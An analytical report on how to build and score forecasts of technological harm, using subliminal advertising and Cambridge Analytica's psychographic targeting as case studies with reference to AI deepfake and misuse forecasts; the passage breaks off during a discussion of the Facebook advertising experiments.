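# Past technology scares and what they teach about forecasting harm from AI

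## How a forecast of technological harm is built and scored

People often disagree about whether a warning about a new technology was wrong, even years later. One example is deepfakes, which are realistic images, audio or video made or altered with AI. Around the 2024 elections, Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, described deepfakes of politicians as "an atomic bomb". Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* contrasts her remark with research that found no significant evidence of AI changing results. Simon and Altay (2025) likewise argued in *Don’t Panic (Yet)* that the predicted large effects did not happen. Yet in the expert survey behind *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026), 78% of respondents still picked election interference by deepfake video as the most urgent risk.

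Election deepfakes, subliminal advertising and psychographic targeting are the three fears that people usually cite as overestimates. Subliminal advertising flashes messages too brief to notice. It became a public scare in the 1950s through an experiment that James Vicary later admitted falsifying, as Upworthy's *How a marketing guru from 1950 instilled a fear of ‘mind control’* recounts. Psychographic targeting matches messages to personality traits inferred from a person's data. Most people know it through Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that collected data on around 87 million Facebook users, according to Wellcome Collection.

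In the rest of this report, a harm forecast is a claim that a technology will cause a stated harm, of a stated size, by a stated date. Such a claim can be wrong in several ways, so it helps to examine its parts separately rather than just call the warning wrong.

### The factors

One can write the size of a harm as a product:

harm = attempts × people reached per attempt × effect per exposure × damage per effect × share not replaceable by older means × share not prevented

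Attempts are the number of times someone uses the technology for the purpose in question during a stated period. People reached per attempt is the number of people who encounter the result, so a fake video that nobody watches still counts as an attempt. Effect per exposure is the average change that one encounter causes in a person's beliefs, behaviour or welfare. For a scam call, it is roughly the chance that the person pays. Damage per effect converts that change into the unit of the forecast, such as votes, dollars or deaths.

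The last two factors are shares between 0 and 1. The share not replaceable by older means excludes the baseline, which is the harm that would have occurred without the technology. For example, a campaign that cannot make a deepfake can still publish a misleading edit. The share not prevented is what remains after mitigation, meaning the harm-reducing action people take in response to the threat.

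Risk modellers already use formulas similar to this product. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success and the damage per successful attack. It calculates this once for a world with little or no AI and again for attackers who have AI, and the difference is the risk that AI adds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) includes the baseline in its equation, which multiplies the existing volume of opportunities for attack by the extra volume that AI enables, the chance of success and the harm per success.

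*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) separates exposure to a persuasive message from acceptance once exposed. Chatbots did about as well as human persuaders in survey experiments that forced people to see the message, but according to the paper, the difficulty of getting voters to see anything at scale might limit the threat for now. The paper estimates that persuading a voter costs $48 to $74 with chatbots and about $100 with traditional campaigning. On a fixed budget, traditional campaigning would therefore have won 48% to 74% as many voters as chatbots, so only 26% to 52% of the voters won by chatbots could not have been won the older way.

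People who warn about a technology often don't subtract the risk that existed without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) call the risk a technology adds beyond existing tools and defences its marginal risk. They point out that language models can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so can the internet. They checked seven studies of how people might misuse open models (those whose weights anyone can download) and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. They add that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed, but it doesn't establish on its own that the technology made society less safe.

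### How errors compound

Suppose a forecaster overstates five of the six factors by a factor of two. The numbers below are invented.

| Factor | Actual | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts (fake videos) | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| People reached per attempt | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Effect per exposure (votes changed per viewer) | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Damage per effect (votes lost per vote changed) | 1 | 1 |
| Share not replaceable by older means | 0.5 | 1 |
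| Share not prevented | 0.5 | 1 |
| Harm | 2,500 votes | 80,000 votes |

The forecast is 32 times too high, because 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32. None of these errors would look outrageous on its own. Two of them can occur without a bad estimate, since a forecaster who never thinks about older means or about prevention has implicitly set both shares to 1. If all five factors were instead understated by half, the forecast would be 32 times too low, at about 78 votes. Errors in different directions partly cancel, so large misses come mainly from errors in the same direction, which may well happen when a forecaster is alarmed by the technology or uninterested in it.

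Multiplying single best guesses can mislead even when each guess is unbiased. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) examines why humans see no sign of other civilisations, but its arithmetic also applies to forecasts of harm. In its example, the chance that intelligent life arises around a given star is the product of nine unknown factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 0.2. If every factor is set to its midpoint, 0.1, the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then hold about 100 civilisations, and the probability that it holds none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If each factor is instead drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time. Using only the midpoints hides the real possibility that the product is far smaller than one in a billion. Forecasters can address this by giving each factor a range and simulating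 many combinations, as Murray and colleagues do. Their experts' estimates of AI's effect on quantities (how many attackers, how many attempts, how much damage) varied much more than their estimates of its effect on probabilities, and the team advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers for now.

The plain product also assumes that the factors don't move together, but they often do. A scam that works attracts imitators, so a large effect per exposure brings more attempts. A fake that spreads widely draws fact-checkers, so wide reach can reduce the share not prevented. Suppose two factors are each equally likely to be 1 or 3. Each averages 2, so the product of the averages is 4. But the average product is 5 if the factors rise and fall together, and 3 if one rises whenever the other falls. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models miss some links of this kind between the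 steps of an attack and leave out how defenders would respond.

The total for some kinds of harm depends on a few extreme events. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) use pandemics as their example in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*. They show that even in a distribution with milder extremes than pandemic deaths, 85% of observations can fall below the average, and half below 13% of it. Someone who correctly forecast the average of such a harm would therefore look like an alarmist in most years. Murray and colleagues think damage from cyberattacks probably follows this pattern too. Forecasters who were simply wrong can also use this defence, so it deserves weight only where separate evidence, such as the record of similar events, shows that the extremes are real.

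### Four readings of a harm that did not happen

Once the date of a forecast has passed, there are four possible verdicts. A hit is a warning of a harm that occurred at about the predicted size, or would have without mitigation. A false alarm is a warning of a harm that would not have reached the predicted size even without mitigation. The forecast of 80,000 changed votes above is a false alarm, although 2,500 votes did change. A miss is a serious harm that forecasters did not predict, or predicted would be much smaller or later than it was. A correct dismissal is a harm that forecasters judged unlikely or minor, and that either did not occur or was minor. Correct dismissals are poorly documented because hardly anyone writes a retrospective about them.

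Sorting cases into these boxes is hard mainly because "it did not happen" can mean four different things.

It can mean that the technology had little or no effect because one of the factors being multiplied was close to zero. Simon and Altay read the 2024 elections roughly this way. They cite a meta-analysis by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman of 40 field experiments (randomised tests in people's ordinary surroundings), which estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. If real campaigns struggle to move voters, it is not obvious why a fake video would do much better. Of the four readings, only this one makes the warning a false alarm.

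A predicted harm may also fail to occur because people prevented it. Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025) describes a critic who cited the 1980s warnings about ozone depletion and skin cancer as an example of exaggeration, when one reason the disaster never came was the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that cut ozone-depleting substances. The paradox is that a prophet whom people believe in time gets less credit afterwards. Taleb and colleagues go further and argue that once a forecast changes what people do, nobody can judge it by its later accuracy. That seems too strong as a general rule, because it would put every heeded warning beyond criticism. A claim of prevention can still be tested by checking whether the mitigation took place, whether it was big enough to matter, and whether places without it fared worse.

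A forecast harm may also occur without anyone measuring it. Murray and colleagues note that companies may keep quiet about a cyberattack to protect their reputation, and that they can only report the attacks they have detected. A lack of reports is good evidence that no harm occurred only if the harm would have been reported.

The remaining reading is that the harm has not happened yet. In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search for software vulnerabilities with open models. In December 2025 Murray and colleagues cited cases from that year in which AI systems had given attackers meaningful help. The later statement concerns AI help with attacks in general, but anyone who had taken the earlier one as permanent reassurance would still have had to reconsider. Kapoor and colleagues themselves expected the risk to change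 as models and defences did. A forecaster can always say "not yet" unless the forecast gave a date, in which case it is wrong if the harm comes late.

### Scoring a set of forecasts

Most careful forecasts are probabilities, and a single outcome rarely shows whether a probability was right. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner give an example in *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* (The Wall Street Journal, 2015). A prediction market put the chance that the US Supreme Court would strike down Barack Obama's health-care law at 75%. When the court upheld the law, a journalist declared the forecast wrong. But the forecast also gave the law a 25% chance of surviving, and events with a 25% chance happen often.

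A series of probability forecasts can be checked for calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about one in five of them happens. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, compared 85 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. Where the forecast chance of rain was 80% or more, it rained only half the time. The forecasters were giving confident warnings too often, and they could use the comparison to correct their probabilities.

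Calibration isn't enough by itself, though. A forecaster can achieve it by quoting the base rate, which is how often an outcome has occurred among comparable past cases, on every single question, without ever telling a dangerous case from a harmless one. Brier's score also rewards telling them apart. In the simpler form that the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* sets out for yes-or-no questions, one takes the gap between each forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), squares it, and averages:

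Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

Zero is perfect and 1 is as bad as possible. Answering 50% every time earns 0.25. (Brier's original version adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so its values run from 0 to 2 and are exactly twice as large.)

Two imaginary forecasters, Ada and Ben, answer the same five questions, each about whether some harm will pass a stated threshold by the end of the year.

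| Question | Happened? | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 80% | 10% |
| 2 | No | 70% | 20% |
| 3 | Yes | 90% | 60% |
| 4 | No | 60% | 10% |
| 5 | No | 80% | 20% |
| Brier score | | 0.428 | 0.052 |

Ben does far better, even though Ada was surer of the one harm that arrived. Anybody who remembered only question 3 would rank them the other way round. Now add a sceptic who answers 2% to everything. The sceptic leans the right way on four questions out of five and scores 0.192, which is worse than the 0.16 that a flat 20%, the true frequency in this set, would have earned. Near-certain dismissal is expensive on the occasion when it fails. (Five questions are far too few to judge anyone in practice.)

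Taleb and colleagues accept that the score suits yes-or-no events but not the size of a loss, where a small error in a probability can accompany an enormous error in the damage. Asking whether losses will exceed each of several thresholds, such as $1 million and $1 billion, recovers some of the information. Taleb and colleagues would consider that nearly useless for managing risk, and they have a point when it comes to deciding how much to spend on protection. But thresholds are still much better than nothing for judging whether somebody's warnings deserve belief.

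A forecast needs a numerical probability before it can be scored. In 1951 US intelligence agencies called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Kent (1964) recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that when he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ran from 20% to 80%. No attack came, so the estimate earns an excellent Brier score of 0.04 if the phrase meant 20% and a very poor 0.64 if it meant 80%. We can't tell from the wording which score it deserves. *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting* reproduces a poll in which people also disagreed about "fair chance", taking it to mean anything from 15% to 75%.

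Jourová's "atomic bomb" remark is even harder to score because she didn't specify an election, a number of votes, a date or a probability.

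## Subliminal advertising: an effect that was never shown

### Vicary's cinema test

On 12 September 1957 James Vicary, a market researcher, told a press conference in New York that he could advertise to people without their noticing, using a tachistoscope, a projector that can show an image for a tiny fraction of a second. According to Messaris (2013), whose *How to Make Money from Subliminal Advertising and Motivation Research* reviews a history by Charles Acland, Vicary claimed that for six weeks the device had flashed "eat popcorn" and "drink Coca-Cola" onto the screen of a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey, during the film. Each flash lasted 1/3,000 of a second and they came five seconds apart, so anyone who watched a two-hour film would have received about 1,400 of them. Sales of Coca-Cola supposedly rose by 18.1% and popcorn by 57.5%. Vicary put the audience at 45,699 people, a number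 that Acland suspects was a guess.

According to the advertising magazine B&T, Vicary thought Americans would be pleased because invisible flashes could replace annoying commercials. *The Subliminal* recounts that some people doubted him and asked what the point was of an advertisement that nobody could see.

Vicary published no data. In *Advertising, Subliminal*, Joel Saegert lists what a reader would need before taking the sales figures seriously. Vicary mentioned no control group that watched the same films without the flashes. He also gave no record of earlier sales on comparable days, with similar weather, crowds and stock at the counter. Hot August weather alone could have raised Coca-Cola sales. Saegert adds that Vicary never explained whether people who never bought refreshments had started to, regular customers had bought more, or Pepsi drinkers had switched. Only the first of these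 changes looks much like the mind control that people came to fear.

People who retold the story changed its few figures. The Wall Street Journal's report of the press conference, reproduced in Radford's *Under the Threshold* (2007), gives the rise in popcorn sales as 57.7%. B&T attributes the larger rise to Coca-Cola and the smaller one to popcorn. *Eat Popcorn the Current State of the Priming Train Wreck* (2022) puts the popcorn figure at 37%, and Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior* gives the length of the flashes as three milliseconds, about nine times as long as Vicary said. These errors are small, but nobody could correct them against the original study because there wasn't one to consult.

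### Demonstrations, broadcast tests and the 1962 interview

Vicary's firm, the Subliminal Projection Company, wanted to get onto television. On 13 January 1958 it gave a demonstration in Washington for members of Congress and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters. Vicary told reporters he had come to get permission and learn the "rules of the road", according to Motion Picture Daily (1958). The audience saw nothing, as promised. Senator Charles Potter said afterwards, "I think I want a hot dog", according to First Things' *Eat Popcorn*. It's hard to see how the demonstration could have failed, since the audience would also have seen nothing with the machine switched off.

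Broadcasters ran tests in which subliminal messages could fail, and Harry Schiller collected several of them in *First Amendment Dialogue and Subliminal Messages*, a law-review note of 1982–83 that argues for a ban. The BBC flashed a four-word news item and invited viewers to identify it. Of the 430 people who replied, 150 claimed to have perceived the message and 20 got it right. This tested perception rather than persuasion, and the 20 correct answers suggest that some viewers could consciously read the message. On alternate days for two weeks, a station in Bangor, Maine, flashed a message every eleven seconds asking viewers to write in. Canadian television flashed "phone now" 352 times in half an hour, and the trade paper Advertising Age reported that nobody phoned.

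The most informative test took place in Bloomington, Indiana, in 1958. Two Indiana University researchers, De Fleur and Petranoff, superimposed very faint words on a station's nightly film. The first messages told viewers to watch a broadcaster named Frank Edwards, and later ones promoted a product. The researchers found no sign that the hidden messages persuaded anyone. In another week they used ordinary commercials, designed to attract as much attention as possible, and sales rose by 282%, so these viewers did respond to advertising they could see. Vicary's story includes no comparison with visible advertising, which is the obvious alternative for an advertiser.

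Broadcasting Telecasting (1957) also reported in November that some FCC engineers doubted the system could work on television at all. A television image stays on screen for about 1/30 of a second, roughly a hundred times as long as one of Vicary's flashes, so viewers would probably notice that something was there. Vicary said he had solved this problem but declined to say how. Messaris illustrates it by inserting the two slogans as single frames in a clip from *Picnic*, the film that people later associated with the Fort Lee test. The flashes aren't always readable, but they are easy to notice. His best estimate of the number of people who have encountered true subliminal advertising since Vicary's day is zero.

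That goes a bit far, because the Indiana researchers hid their words by making them faint rather than brief, and frame rates don't limit how faint an image can be. Schiller describes such low-contrast images as the successor to the tachistoscope. But Messaris is surely right that the reach of subliminal advertising stayed tiny.

The company soon went out of business. In a 1962 interview with Advertising Age, Vicary said that it had done no research beyond what it needed to file a patent, and that he had a small amount of data, "too small to be meaningful". According to Radford, he also said in the interview that all he had accomplished was to put a new word into common use. His words leave room for some kind of trial, although writers often describe them as a confession that he invented the whole experiment. The claimed sales rises are worthless as evidence in either case.

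### How the fear spread and lasted

The alarm began within weeks of the press conference. *The Nation* called subliminal advertising "the most alarming and outrageous discovery since Mr. Gatling invented his gun", as Messaris recounts. Norman Cousins, the editor of the *Saturday Review*, opened an editorial with "Welcome to 1984" and asked why a device that could sell popcorn couldn't also sell politicians. In 1958 the novelist Aldous Huxley imagined a dictator installing subliminal projectors in schools and hospitals. People were already comparing subliminal advertising to nuclear weapons, as Jourová later did with deepfakes, and Fullerton (2010) took the title *A virtual social H‐bomb* from that comparison. Fullerton judges many of the reactions "wildly overblown" and blames the fearful intellectual climate of Cold War America.

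By then Vicary was claiming much less than his critics feared. He told Broadcasting Telecasting that the messages could get through only to psychologically receptive viewers. At the Washington demonstration, his company's representatives said the technique would not turn a Republican into a Democrat, though they thought it could get people out to vote. Cousins himself had extended the popcorn claim to politics, and no experiment supported that extension.

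Politicians and broadcasters acted before anyone had established whether the technique worked. About 20 members of Congress had written to the FCC by November 1957. Its chairman, John Doerfer, replied that the commission was investigating but might not have complete jurisdiction. The three main television networks had banned the technique by the January demonstration. In February Representative Jim Wright introduced a bill that would punish each offence with a fine of up to $5,000, 30 days in prison, or both, as Television Digest (1958) reported. In June the broadcasters' trade association barred its members from using subliminal advertising, according to The Straight Dope's *Does subliminal advertising work?*, and Britain and Australia banned it outright.

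Vicary's admission did little to end the belief in subliminal advertising. In *The Hidden Persuaders*, a bestseller from the same year as the press conference, Vance Packard had already told readers that marketers were manipulating them in ways they couldn't see. Wilson Bryan Key revived the idea in the 1970s with *Subliminal Seduction*. His best-known example is a gin advertisement in which the reflections on three ice cubes seem to spell S-E-X. Key used "subliminal" differently from Vicary, because readers can look at such an image for as long as they like and see the letters once someone points them out. Key also claimed that hidden images like this had appeared in every sizeable North American political campaign for at least 25 years.

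Around Christmas 1973, viewers complained about a television commercial for a children's game called Husker-Du, which flashed the words "get it". The company blamed an overenthusiastic young man at its production house and withdrew the commercial. The incident finally prompted the FCC to issue a formal notice in January 1974, which declared subliminal broadcasts contrary to the public interest because they were meant to deceive, whether or not they worked. According to FindLaw's *Subliminal perception* (2025), federal regulations still pointed broadcasters to that notice in January 2025. Time reports that the FCC granted one exception, to a television station reportedly in Wichita, Kansas. According to Schiller, a Wichita station flashed a message urging a murderer to contact the police chief, but it didn't work.

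The FCC's reasoning explains how a rule can remain sensible after the forecast behind it has failed. People can object to hidden messages as dishonest whether or not the messages work. The rule is therefore poor evidence that regulators believed in the danger, although people may well have read it that way.

Schiller certainly thought the danger was real. He begins his argument by calling subliminal persuasion "ubiquitous", and suggests that the best evidence that it works may be the money advertisers spend on it. This is a weak argument, since companies buy plenty of things that don't work, and advertisers probably never spent much on subliminal persuasion anyway. Saegert cites a 1994 survey in which advertising professionals generally denied using the technique. People who used it might deny it, but Saegert also points out how many people would have to keep the secret, including the client,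 its lawyers, the agency and the network. The Husker-Du commercial fits his account, since viewers caught it quickly.

### What laboratory experiments found

People may still be affected by things they don't consciously see. The standard method for studying such effects is masked priming. An experimenter shows a word or picture, called the prime, for a few hundredths of a second. A pattern or row of letters, called the mask, then appears in the same place to stop the participant from consciously seeing the prime. The participant then does a task, such as deciding whether a string of letters is a word. If people respond faster to "nurse" after a hidden "doctor" than after a hidden "table", the prime had an effect. A careful experimenter also checks whether participants can report the prime, because the effect is unconscious only if they didn't consciously see it.

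Subliminal effects are real but small. According to Radford, Norman Dixon, a leading researcher on the subject, documented changes in skin response, one-word reports and reaction times measured in fractions of a second. Dixon regarded this evidence as reliable but saw no valid published evidence that anybody could use these effects for mind control. Nicholas Epley and colleagues argued in a Center for Inquiry (1999) magazine article that subliminal persuasion was less far-fetched than sceptics supposed. They were replying to *The Cargo Cult Science of Subliminal Persuasion* (Pratkanis, 1992), and they accepted its debunking of Vicary.

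Advertising is a much harder test than reaction time, because the hidden message has to change what somebody buys. In 1970 Del Hawkins reported that subliminal stimuli could affect people in conditions resembling advertising, and other writers cited the result widely. Hawkins and Sharon Beatty tried to reproduce the effect in 1989, failed, and retracted the claim. Saegert, writing before the more recent drink experiments, knew of no successful replication of any such study in an advertising-like setting.

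In 1996 Charles Trappey pooled the existing studies in a meta-analysis and found that subliminal messages accounted for a negligible amount of the variation in consumers' choices. That measure can make a commercially valuable effect look tiny. In an invented example, half of a large group sees a hidden brand name, and 55% of them choose the brand, against 45% of the others. The hidden name accounts for only 1% of the variation (0.1 squared), but a gain of 10 percentage points would be valuable to an advertiser. Trappey's result is good evidence against a large average effect, but it can't show that the average effect is zero or that nobody is affected.

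Commercial self-help tapes allowed a more direct test. By the 1980s companies were selling audio tapes with inaudible messages that would supposedly improve the listener's memory, self-esteem or golf. Anthony Greenwald, Pratkanis and colleagues (1991) gave volunteers commercial tapes for memory or self-esteem but swapped the labels on some of them, so some people who thought they were working on their memory heard the self-esteem messages. The test was double-blind, meaning that neither the volunteers nor the staff who measured them knew which tape was which. Swapping the labels separates the effect of the messages from the effect of expecting them to work, which ordinary customers can't tell apart. If the messages work, people should improve at whatever is on the tape, but if any benefit comes from expectation, it should match the label.

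The hidden messages did not produce the promised improvements, but many volunteers believed they had improved in the way the label had led them to expect. Customer testimonials for such products are therefore almost worthless as evidence, as is a cinema owner's impression that the popcorn queue was longer.

The best evidence that subliminal advertising can work comes from an experiment similar to Vicary's. Johan Karremans, Wolfgang Stroebe and Jasper Claus (2006) flashed the name of a drink brand, Lipton Ice, to some participants and a neutral string of letters to others, then asked them all to choose between drinks. The hidden name made people more likely to choose the brand, but only if they were thirsty. Scientific American likewise concludes that subliminal advertisements can influence behaviour "only under certain circumstances".

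The participants in the thirst study were looking at a screen in a laboratory and chose a drink soon afterwards, so an effect was much more likely to appear than in a viewer who sees a commercial and shops days later. Well-known priming results have also failed to replicate since. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman warned about the problem in 2012, and the "train wreck" in the title of the 2022 article echoes his warning. The worst failures concerned claims that a subtle cue, often a visible one, changes complicated behaviour such as how fast people walk down a corridor. The finding that people recognise related words faster has replicated far better. Choosing a drink lies somewhere between the two, so it seems reasonable to treat the thirst result as plausible and the size of the effect as unsettled.

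### Which factor failed

The 1950s forecast was wrong mainly about the effect per exposure. If a hidden brand name influences only thirsty people, the average effect depends on the share of viewers who are thirsty. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it raises the share choosing the brand by 10 percentage points among thirsty viewers, and that one viewer in ten is thirsty. The average effect is then one percentage point, or less if the effect fades before people reach a shop. Vicary's cinema would have been close to the ideal place to look for this effect, with salty popcorn to make people thirsty and a drinks counter in the lobby.

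An effect like this is also different in kind from the larger ones people feared. It nudges a choice that somebody is about to make anyway, in favour of something that already meets a need. Senator Potter had warned that subliminal advertising could make a teetotaller want beer, but that would mean creating the need. It is not clear what need would correspond to thirst in an election.

Other factors were small too. Few people attempted subliminal advertising, and hardly anybody saw it. Older methods could probably have produced nearly all of any effect it had, given how well ordinary commercials did in Indiana. Messaris notes that research on subliminal advertising has compared hidden messages with no message, but not with the same message in plain view. An advertiser who can reach people openly gains from hiding the message only if hiding it works better.

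The bans on subliminal advertising probably reduced the number of attempts, but they can't account for the lack of harm in the way the Montreal Protocol can for the ozone layer, because the messages also failed where no ban stopped them. In the Canadian and Indiana tests, the messages were broadcast and didn't have the intended effect. Sellers of self-help tapes could legally include hidden messages for customers who wanted them to work, and those messages had no measurable effect either.

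Subliminal advertising was therefore a false alarm, but the evidence debunks only Vicary's experiment, not the whole idea. There is still weak support for the narrower claim that a hidden brand name can sometimes sway the choice of a person who is already thirsty.

### Subliminal techniques in the EU's AI Act

Article 9 of the EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive bans subliminal techniques in commercial communications, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* explains. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, adds a prohibition that covers AI systems using "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

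The second prohibition is much narrower than it sounds, because four conditions must all hold:

1. Somebody places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
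4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that nobody has to intend the manipulation. It also explains that the second condition covered only subliminal techniques in the European Commission's original proposal, and that the European Parliament had manipulative and deceptive ones added. Critics had called "subliminal" too narrow to cover the manipulation that people were worried about, an objection that Mougenot, Deterding, You and colleagues discuss in a paper on the draft.

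The Commission adopted non-binding guidelines on these prohibitions on 4 February 2025. According to the law firm Freshfields, they define subliminal techniques as ones that can influence behaviour while the person remains unaware of the influence, how it works or its effects. One example is an image hidden inside other visual content, which the viewer doesn't consciously perceive but the brain may still process. This is recognisably Vicary's idea, but the definition can also cover a message that a person reads in full without realising how it influences her.

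Unlike the FCC's notice and Article 9, the third and fourth conditions make the size of the effect part of the legal test. If an AI system hid a drink's name in a video and thirsty viewers became slightly more likely to buy that drink, the technique would fit the guidelines' example, but it would be hard to argue that anyone had suffered significant harm. The same video shown as a television commercial would breach Article 9 even if it had no effect on sales.

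## Psychographic targeting: from laboratory findings to votes

Cambridge Analytica, like Vicary's company, was selling the technique that people came to fear. It offered political campaigns a service with four steps: collect people's Facebook data, infer their personalities from it, send them advertisements matched to those personalities, and thereby change how they vote. Psychologists have published real evidence for the second and third steps, which makes this fear harder to dismiss than the fear of hidden messages about popcorn.

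### Collecting the data

The most detailed account of what the company did comes from the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law in Britain. Its staff seized equipment under warrant and examined 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents. Their final account, ICO (2020), is a letter from the commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, to a parliamentary committee in October 2020.

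The data came from Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, who ran a Facebook app called thisisyourdigitallife that included a personality quiz. About 300,000 people used the app. At the time, Facebook also let apps collect data about users' friends, unless the friends had restricted this in their privacy settings, so the app gathered data on up to 87 million people. In June 2014 Kogan's company agreed to sell the data, or predictions derived from it, to SCL Elections, which mostly traded as Cambridge Analytica. SCL eventually received data on about 30 million registered US voters. That figure is a better guide to the firm's possible reach than 87 million, but it counts the people the firm had profiles for, not those who saw an advertisement.

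The company merged these profiles into a much larger database, most of which it had bought. Its marketing material claimed "over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans", which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration. By September 2015 the database included 3,000 items of consumer data on each of 100 million people, but only ten psychographic measures on each of 30 million. Any rival campaign could also buy voter files and consumer data. So if the company did change votes, it probably did so partly with ordinary data that had nothing to do with Facebook or personality.

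### Inferring personality

Psychologists normally measure personality with a questionnaire, but a campaign can't get millions of voters to fill one in. It can instead estimate their personalities from their Facebook likes. Michal Kosinski, a psychologist who never worked for Cambridge Analytica, pioneered many of the techniques, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, where he taught.

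In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) used a database of millions of Facebook users' likes and their answers to a 100-question personality test. For each like, they calculated the average personality of the people who had it. Liking "Stargate" or "Computers" was associated with introversion, and liking "Making People Laugh" with extraversion. Researchers can use these averages to guess how extraverted somebody is without giving them the test. Matz and Kosinski (2019) write that researchers can also estimate political ideology and sexual orientation from likes, tweets or purchase records.

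Guesses like these can be right about groups and still often wrong about individuals. Suppose the correlation between people's predicted and actual extraversion is 0.4, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. (The number is only an illustration.) If both scores follow a bell curve, the share of people whom the prediction puts on the correct side of the average is:

share correct = ½ + arcsin(0.4) / π ≈ 0.63

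The predictions would classify about 63% of voters correctly, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Over a third of voters would therefore receive the message meant for the opposite personality, and the campaign would get only about a quarter of the benefit of knowing everyone's true personality (13 percentage points out of a possible 50). The loss might be smaller, because most of the mistakes would involve people near the middle of the personality scale, for whom the choice of message presumably matters least.

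Cambridge Analytica's own predictions were probably not very good. The ICO found that the company's models had some success with the people whose data it had used to build them, but were likely much less accurate for anybody else. This is a common problem, since a model given hundreds of likes per person can learn coincidences that don't hold for new people. The company mostly tried standard methods from free software libraries to see which predicted best. Some of its staff doubted the predictions, and some worried about what the company's leaders were saying in public about its influence.

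### Matching advertisements to personality

The best evidence that matching advertisements to people's personalities works comes from three field experiments on Facebook, in which Matz and colleagues reached about 3.7 million people.

In the first experiment, a British beauty retailer advertised to women for a week. The researchers picked one audience whose likes were typical of introverts and another whose likes were typical of extraverts, then showed each audience some advertisements written for introverts and some for extraverts. The second experiment used the same design to advertise a crossword app, but the trait was openness to experience, which is roughly a preference for novelty over convention. The third promoted a puzzle game to fans of similar games, who were introverted on average. It compared the company's usual slogan, which promised "intense action", with a soothing one about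 winding down after a hard day.

| Product and response | Comparison | Matched | Comparison rate | Relative rise | Extra responses per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products, purchases | Mismatched advertisement | 0.0151% | 0.0098% | 54% | 5 |
| Crossword app, installs | Mismatched advertisement | 0.661% | 0.507% | 30% | 154 |
| Puzzle game, installs | Company's usual advertisement | 0.374% | 0.324% | 15% | 50 |

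The 54% rise, which the paper's abstract rounds to "up to 50% more purchases", comes from 238 purchases among 1.58 million women who saw matched advertisements and 152 among 1.55 million who saw mismatched ones. The relative rise mattered to the retailer, which spent about £8 on matched advertising for each purchase and about £13 on mismatched advertising. For concerns about mass manipulation, the absolute rise is more relevant. It was about 0.005 percentage points, meaning that about one woman in 19,000 behaved differently.

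Comparing matched advertisements with mismatched ones also overstates the benefit of targeting. A campaign without personality data would send everybody the same message, which would suit about half of them by chance. If a mismatched advertisement produces 100 purchases and a matched one produces 150, the single message produces about 125, so targeting adds 20% rather than 50%. The puzzle game experiment came closer to comparing targeting with a single message and found a 15% rise, although part of that rise may have come from the soothing slogan appealing more to people in general.

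Matching also may not have caused the whole difference. Within the audience an advertiser picks, the platform chooses who sees each advertisement by predicting how relevant it is to each user, so different advertisements reach different mixes of people (Braun and Schwartz, 2024). Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected to the experiments on these grounds. The women who saw the extravert advertisements may already have differed from those who saw the introvert ones, even within the same audience.

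Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's algorithm was highly unlikely to explain their results. They are right that the simplest version of the objection fails. If the algorithm had merely shown one advertisement to people who were more likely to buy, that advertisement would have sold more to both audiences. In the beauty experiment, each audience bought more after seeing the advertisement matched to it. But an algorithm that judges each pairing of user and advertisement separately could also produce this pattern. In the crossword experiment, one advertisement reached 18,210 people in the low-openness audience and the other reached 8,926, which isn't what an even random split would produce. An experiment could avoid the problem by randomly assigning individual users to advertisements and counting all of them, whether or not they saw their advertisement. Sharp and colleagues went further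 and argued that the findings refute psychological targeting. Matz and colleagues rejected that argument in *Reply to Sharp et al* (2018).

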